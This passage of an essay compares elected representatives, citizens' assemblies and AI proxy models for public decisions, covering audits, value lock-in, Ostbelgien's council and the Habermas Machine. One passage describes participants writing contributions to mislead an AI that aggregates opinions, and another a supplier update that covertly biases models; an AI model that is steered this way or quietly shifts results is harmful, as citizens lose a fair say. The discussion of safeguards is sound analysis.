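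Whoever writes the test of who counts as informed can also steer the outcome. Bagg, arguing against giving the vote only to people who pass an exam, warns of "epistemic" gerrymandering. A mapmaker can only divide up a fixed set of voters, but a government that writes the exam can change who votes, then use its new majority to adjust the exam again. The danger is smaller in modelled democracy because it excludes nobody. Still, the regression estimates what informed people think from the views of those who score well. Questions about public finance will favour accountants, while questions about disability benefits will favour people who claim them, and the two groups may want different things from a hospital budget.

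The supplier of a language model also has control, because every citizen's model may run on one company's system. Suppose that 480,000 of the region's million adults prefer nurses and 520,000 prefer beds. If each person's model had a one in five chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 200,000 predictions would be wrong. But the errors would go in both directions, so the count would be about 488,000 for nurses and 512,000 for beds, and beds would still win.

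A second set of models could be much more accurate but share one fault. The supplier's latest update makes them predict wrongly for one in 20 of the people who want beds and correctly for everyone else. Only 26,000 predictions are wrong, an eighth as many as before, but nurses win by 506,000 to 494,000. An official who checked only the share of correct predictions would prefer the second set.

The count would look the same whether the fault was an accident or a favour to the nursing company. The company would have to corrupt 51 people to buy a majority in an assembly of 101, and any of them might talk, but it could shift a million models through one person with access to the right setting. The change would also reach every citizen at once, whereas a biased newspaper reaches only its readers and a dishonest returning officer only one district.

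People outside the supplier may also be able to steer the result. When an AI system combines many people's written opinions into a joint statement, a participant can write a contribution designed to mislead it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studies such attacks with data from a 2023 British deliberative experiment. The attacks can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus, and their success varies with how opinion is divided and what rhetoric is used. The thesis also reports that reasoning makes the models harder to mislead. When an attack succeeds, the final statement may read well and give the other participants no sign that one person had far more influence on it than the rest.

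### Open code, rival models and outside audits

Publishing the code is the simplest safeguard. For a regression, it provides most of the protection needed, because critics could run all 1,024 versions and show where the official one falls in the range of results. It provides less for a language model, but if the supplier releases the model itself, outsiders can at least test it and keep a copy of the old version after an update. The interviews would have to stay secret in either case, so the public could not check all the inputs.

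Another safeguard is to ask several suppliers and take their models' majority answer. Suppose each of five models has a 10 percent chance of getting the hospital question wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If they all learned from similar text and make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the four extra models add expense without improving accuracy. The Korean reactor experiment, in which six models from four companies all ended up on the wrong side, suggests that shared errors are a real possibility. Rival models would protect better against a supplier who cheats than against shared errors, since the other suppliers would have no reason to cheat in the same direction.

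Outside auditors could see the confidential data, but if the government chooses and pays them, they have a reason to overlook problems. Each of the main parties could instead appoint its own auditors, as parties send observers to a vote count. After every update to the model, the auditors would need to answer a precise question, such as whether the update moved the result towards one side by more than an agreed amount. They could test this by running the old and new versions on the same sample of people and comparing both with what those people say when asked. Comparing with people's own answers works for present opinions, but for idealised views the auditors would have no true answers to compare with, so they could detect that an update had moved the result but couldn't tell which version was right.

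The region could make their job easier by fixing the model, the instructions and the rule for combining people's views before anyone knows which question the system will decide. A company that wants the nursing contract would then have to corrupt the system without knowing whether the next decision will be about nurses, schools or a bridge.

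## Which method suits which decision, and can they be combined?

A region that fixes its rules in advance still has to choose which questions go to elected politicians, which to an assembly and which, if any, to a model. It helps to ask how often a decision comes up, how technical it is, how much it depends on values, and whether it can be undone. Each feature makes some of the five criteria matter more and others less.

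| Feature | What matters more | What matters less | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes up often | Cost | Representativeness in each single case | Representatives and the officials they supervise |
| Technical | Accountability and resistance to capture, because outsiders can't easily spot a bad choice | Representativeness | Representatives with expert staff, perhaps with an oversight jury |
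| Turns on values | Representativeness and contestability | Cost | An assembly that advises voters or parliament |
| Hard to undo | Resistance to capture, and contestability before the decision | Cost, and accountability afterwards | Several bodies that must all agree |

Suppose the region decides 2,000 times a year which ward gets a new scanner or which patient gets a home nurse. If an assembly made each decision, at the 6,000 hours of citizens' time in the earlier illustration, the total would be 12 million hours a year, or 12 hours for each adult in a region of a million adults. Officials are better suited to these decisions, because each mistake is small and the region can judge how well they do over many of them. A proxy model is also easiest to test on frequent decisions, because the region can compare hundreds of its predictions with what people say.

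Technical decisions often involve a choice about values. Specialists can estimate how many years of life a drug adds, but not how much tax a year of life is worth. An assembly could set the most that the region should pay for a year of life, and officials could apply that limit to 200 treatments, which would reduce the citizens' time needed to 30 hours per treatment. But a technical assumption can contain a disputed value judgment, such as whether a year of life at 80 counts as much as one at 30, so whoever separates the technical questions from the value questions gains influence.

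Assemblies have most to offer on questions of value and on questions where politicians have a stake. The political theorist Jan-Werner Mueller, quoted in *Mueller on Landemore* (2021), would use chambers chosen by lot for moral disputes such as abortion, and for the shape of election districts, legislators' salaries and the size of parliament. But Landa and Pevnick give a reason for caution about election districts. They think interest groups left British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform alone partly because nobody could tell in advance who would win or lose from the reform. Parties know which district map they want, so an assembly that drew the map would attract much more pressure.

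### Choices that nobody can undo

If home nursing fails, a new majority can pay to restore the hospital beds. Choices about humanity's long-term values may be much harder to reverse. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. He thinks advanced AI could make this possible, because a system with fixed goals can copy itself and run indefinitely. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts a permanently bad society as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, since both destroy humanity's potential.

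Elections protect people partly by letting them reverse mistakes. Suppose a bad choice does 1 unit of harm a year, and voters have a 50 percent chance of reversing it at each election, held every four years. It then lasts eight years on average and does 8 units of harm. If nobody can reverse it for a thousand years, it does 1,000 units, so even a 1 percent chance of making such a mistake carries an expected harm of 10 units, which is worse than making the reversible one for certain. The threat of losing office also weakens when harm takes fifty years to appear, because the officials responsible have retired by then and many of the people harmed weren't born when those officials made the decision.

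An undetected error in a model also does more harm when the decision is permanent. If the region uses its model repeatedly, auditors can keep asking real people and may catch a fault before the next decision. If a model is used once to settle humanity's values, auditors who find a fault afterwards are too late to correct the decision. Later agreement wouldn't prove the model right, since people may endorse the chosen values only because they grew up under them.

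Ord proposes that once humanity has made itself reasonably safe, it should spend a long time working out which future is best before it takes any irreversible step. He calls this the Long Reflection. Suppose the right choice gains 1 a year for a thousand years and the wrong one loses 1 a year. Deciding today with an 80 percent chance of being right is worth 800 − 200 = 600. If fifty years of study raised the chance to 90 percent, the choice would be worth 855 − 95 = 760 over the remaining 950 years. Even a rise to 82 percent would justify the delay.

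Waiting is also dangerous. If each year of delay carries a 1 percent risk of a disaster that deciding now would prevent, humanity has about a 60 percent chance of getting through the fifty years, and the 760 falls to about 460. This is a good reason to follow Ord's order, which puts safety before reflection.

MacAskill wants to keep options open through free speech and political experiments, so that moral views can keep improving. He admits that, paradoxically, preventing lock-in may require locking in some institutions, such as a rule against abolishing free speech. Yudkowsky's extrapolation was also meant to leave room for moral growth. As a safeguard, he considered letting one person, called the Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome and stop the machine, but not change its course. One person's veto is a weak defence, though it is less tempting to seize than the power to steer the machine.

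A more familiar safeguard is to require several bodies to agree. Suppose a parliament, an assembly and a referendum would each approve a bad proposal 10 percent of the time and a good one 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve a bad proposal once in a thousand times and a good one about 73 percent of the time. Losing about a quarter of good proposals would be too many for a hospital budget but acceptable for permanent choices, because people can bring back a proposal that failed. However, one misleading campaign could deceive all three bodies, and then the extra approvals would add little protection. A model of idealised views might serve as a further veto, but it is poorly suited to giving approval because nobody can check its answer against what people would really think.

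### An elected chamber beside one chosen by lot

In *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, Abizadeh (2020) proposes combining an elected chamber with one chosen by lot, and would turn Canada's appointed Senate into a citizens' assembly. In his view, elections let people act politically and hold representatives to account, while lotteries are equal and impartial, so each supplies what the other lacks. He wants the second chamber to protect everyone from capture by the powerful few, whereas people once defended second chambers as a home for a wiser elite or as protection for the few against the many.

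In an earlier version, described in *Notes on McGill Sortition Workshop* (2017), the lottery would balance the regions, and people could decline to serve. Letting people decline brings back the bias that comes from volunteering. In *Randomly selected assembly would be a disaster* (2016), Paul Massicotte, a Canadian senator, objected on grounds of skill, comparing the plan to filling the Olympic hockey team from the queue at Tim Hortons, a coffee chain. The comparison fits drafting a tax code better than judging whether a law is fair.

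The effect of adding a randomly selected chamber to an elected one depends largely on the new chamber's powers. In *Legislature by Lot*, John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright propose two chambers with equal powers, each able to introduce laws and vote on the other's. Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin, in *A Randomly Selected Chamber*, would leave the elected chamber's powers untouched. Landa and Pevnick describe two weaker versions. In John McCormick's, citizens chosen by lot could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during their one-year term. In Alex Zakaras's, the chamber could only accept or reject bills that the elected legislature had passed.

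Landa and Pevnick think elected politicians would get round both limits. They could split their programme into many small bills, of which McCormick's chamber could stop only one. Against Zakaras's chamber, they could propose a bill that its members only slightly prefer to the status quo. Suppose the region spends 20 million on home nursing, the citizens' chamber wants 50 million and the elected chamber wants 90 million. The citizens prefer anything between 20 and 80 million to the current 20, so the elected chamber proposes 79 million and wins. That is 11 million less than the elected chamber wanted, but still 29 million more than the citizens wanted.

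Giving the two chambers equal powers would solve this problem, but it would also give people more reason to bribe the members. The pairing partly makes up for the ways the elected chamber differs from the public, but it adds either a weak chamber or a powerful one whose members nobody can remove, and the two chambers may deadlock. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, published a more modest proposal to attach temporary citizens' assemblies to the existing Senate. Members could meet full time while the Senate is in recess. Their conclusions would reach parliament without immediately getting caught up in party politics, and the members would never become legislators.

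### Would parties absorb the citizens?

Parties could still come to dominate a permanent chamber chosen by lot. Those in the elected chamber would have staff, briefings and a position on every bill, and a bus driver considering his fortieth bill of the year would be tempted to rely on the party label, as voters and legislators already do. Landa and Pevnick expect organised groups to court members chosen by lot. If those groups succeeded, the lottery would produce a second party chamber without the elections that constrain the first.

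Party leaders would have less control over these members than over their own, since they couldn't threaten to drop them at the next election. But a member who became well known might want a seat in the elected chamber, and a party could offer him one. He would then put some value on office, and his prospects would depend on the party. To prevent this, the law could bar former members from standing for some years, but that would also keep out people from working-class jobs who had just gained the experience and contacts that such candidates usually lack.

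The objection is weaker when more members have no party. Suppose a chamber of 300 contains 120 people who lean towards party A, 105 who lean towards party B and 75 who lean towards neither. Even if every partisan votes as their party wants, party A must persuade 31 of the 75 to pass a bill, and party B must persuade 46. If almost everyone leans towards one party or the other, the randomly selected chamber would add little to the elected one except expense. In *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition*, Bouricius (2018), a former member of Vermont's House of Representatives, rejects pairing the two kinds of chamber altogether.

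### A permanent council in Ostbelgien

East Belgium (Ostbelgien), Belgium's German-speaking Community, has the best-documented permanent link between a parliament and citizens chosen by lot. Its parliament created the system by decree in February 2019. A standing council of 24 former assembly members chooses the topics for the assemblies, and a third of the council is replaced after each assembly.

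The decree also requires parliament and the government to reply. Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024), in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*, describe three public meetings. At the first, citizens present their recommendations. At the second, four to six weeks later, politicians respond and must justify any refusal. At the third, a year after that, they report what they have done. In the meantime, the council can question ministers and committees.

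Politicians don't have to accept the citizens' assemblies' recommendations. Belgium's constitution reserves decisions for elected representatives, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Länderbericht Belgien* (2024). On the day the decree passed, a speaker for the regional party Vivant complained that this right to refuse showed who wanted to keep power (Vivant published the speech in 2019). Gebauer and colleagues tracked all 45 recommendations from the first two assemblies and classified the politicians' replies.

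| Reply | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| "Already exists" | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Politicians therefore backed a third of the recommendations more or less as the citizens wrote them. This figure counts statements of support, not laws. "Major changes" could mean a different policy. For example, the care assembly wanted several kinds of nursing training, with easy movement between them, to compete with neighbouring Germany. The authorities feared that quality would fall and said they couldn't act without Belgium's other language communities. Instead, they offered easier entry for students who already had vocational training in care.

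Some of the failures came from poor preparation, as nobody had told the members which matters the Community controls or which policies it already had. The pandemic also interrupted both assemblies. Gebauer and colleagues couldn't tell whether politicians were picking the recommendations that suited them.

Later results look better, though it is hard to prove what caused them. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) lists new money to attract young people into nursing, easier access to low-income housing, and a ban on smartphones in schools. Citizens proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total one, which took effect in 2025. Parliament might have banned the phones anyway, but the example shows that a permanent system is useful because one group can return to another's unfinished business.

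Ostbelgien thus addresses a weakness of temporary assemblies, which disband before anyone acts on their proposals. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that council members now meet ministers regularly and sit in on committee meetings, which goes beyond the decree. The work is slow, however. On migrant integration, parliament gave its opinion in November 2023, and the draft report on what it had done followed 15 months later, in February 2025 (Mehr Demokratie, *You can never do enough for integration*). Parliament first planned one to three assemblies a year but has cut this to five per legislative term because staff and council couldn't keep up.

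The arrangement also gives politicians a way to influence the agenda. At first the council considered topics from the public only if they had 100 signatures, and just two of the 23 proposals in the first round did. Velghe and colleagues report that parliament has dropped the threshold, but that the council must now take at least one topic from parliament's leadership. According to the broadcaster BRF, the council chooses that topic from three suggestions. This makes politicians more likely to use the answer, but it also lets them keep an awkward question off their list of suggestions. Luxembourg may be the next to set up a permanent assembly, and a study published by its parliament, Chambre des Députés (2026), suggests building in reasoned official replies and citizens' follow-up committees from the start.

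### A machine that drafts the compromise

AI can also help people deliberate without replacing them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several joint statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick one statement, which the members criticise and the language model then revises.

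Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups agreed more after the process than before. The ranking model is a small proxy model, but its mistakes do limited damage because the people it imitates read the statement minutes later and can reject it. This check is much stronger than any available for an idealised view. The system saves facilitators time and lets many groups work at once. But members don't discuss the issue with each other or hear from experts, and a group can agree on a statement that is false.

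In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn that software of this kind may weaken abilities that people gain by deliberating. They object to tools that generate a consensus "without human encounter", and to presenting a machine's summary to people as "what you said". They prefer live translation, or software that alerts a group when it has ignored a strong objection. They call it a hypothesis that decisions are better when the process trains the participants. Most of them work for organisations that promote assemblies or build tools for them.

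Tools that summarise written comments extend the same idea to more people. According to Weinberg, Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Such summaries can lose minority views, so Weinberg would bar a tool from public use unless independent tests showed that it preserved dissenting comments about as well as human summarisers do. He also suggests using AI to trace what officials did with each recommendation, which would reduce the work that has overloaded Ostbelgien's staff.

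### Proxies that ask first

A proxy that only advises leaves every vote to the citizen. One that refers questions to the citizen when its confidence is low, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, casts the remaining votes itself. Suppose this second proxy would be wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If it refers its 20 least certain guesses to the citizen and half of those are wrong, ten errors remain. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, those 20 guesses would contain only about four errors, leaving about 16.

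Over 300 decisions, the driver would answer 60 questions. At five minutes each, that takes five hours, compared with three hours for an election in the earlier illustration. He gets a say on single issues, which he did not have with the bundled vote. But he never sees the questions on which the proxy was confident and wrong, unless he checks a few at random. The wording of its questions and advice can also sway him. Chwalisz and colleagues favour software that asks people to spell out their own values and points out tensions in their reasoning, rather than software that infers a position for them.

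### Citizens who write the model's rules

No known assembly has set the rules for a model of idealised views. The closest examples are the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies" and Anthropic's experiments with "collective constitutional AI", in which members of the public help to write principles for a language model. Weinberg calls these efforts promising but at an early stage. They address how a model should behave, but not what an absent citizen would think.

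Before anyone knew the question, an assembly of 100 citizens could decide which evidence counts, which speakers to include and which traits of a person stay the same when he learns more. The modellers would then run every version of the model that these rules allow and publish the full range of results. A second group would audit the model by studying a question themselves, and the region could compare their conclusions with the model's prediction. A third group, drawn later, could suspend the system.

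This would stop a minister or supplier from defining "informed" to suit themselves, which is the model's worst weakness. It would also give the driver a public rule to challenge. But the members would depend on technical staff to explain the choices, much as short-term legislators depend on civil servants. Someone would also have to decide what to teach the people who define "informed", and that choice changed the answer for the two invented hospital panels.

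The audit also takes time. If 400 people each spend 15 hours on a question, they use 6,000 hours, as much as the illustrative assembly did. Auditing every decision would use up all the time saved, while auditing one in twenty would average 300 hours per decision. Even with no bias among the volunteers, a panel of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points. It could detect the error if a model estimated 60 percent support for home nurses when informed residents were evenly split, but it couldn't distinguish 51 percent from 49. On a question that close, the region would do better to let the residents vote.
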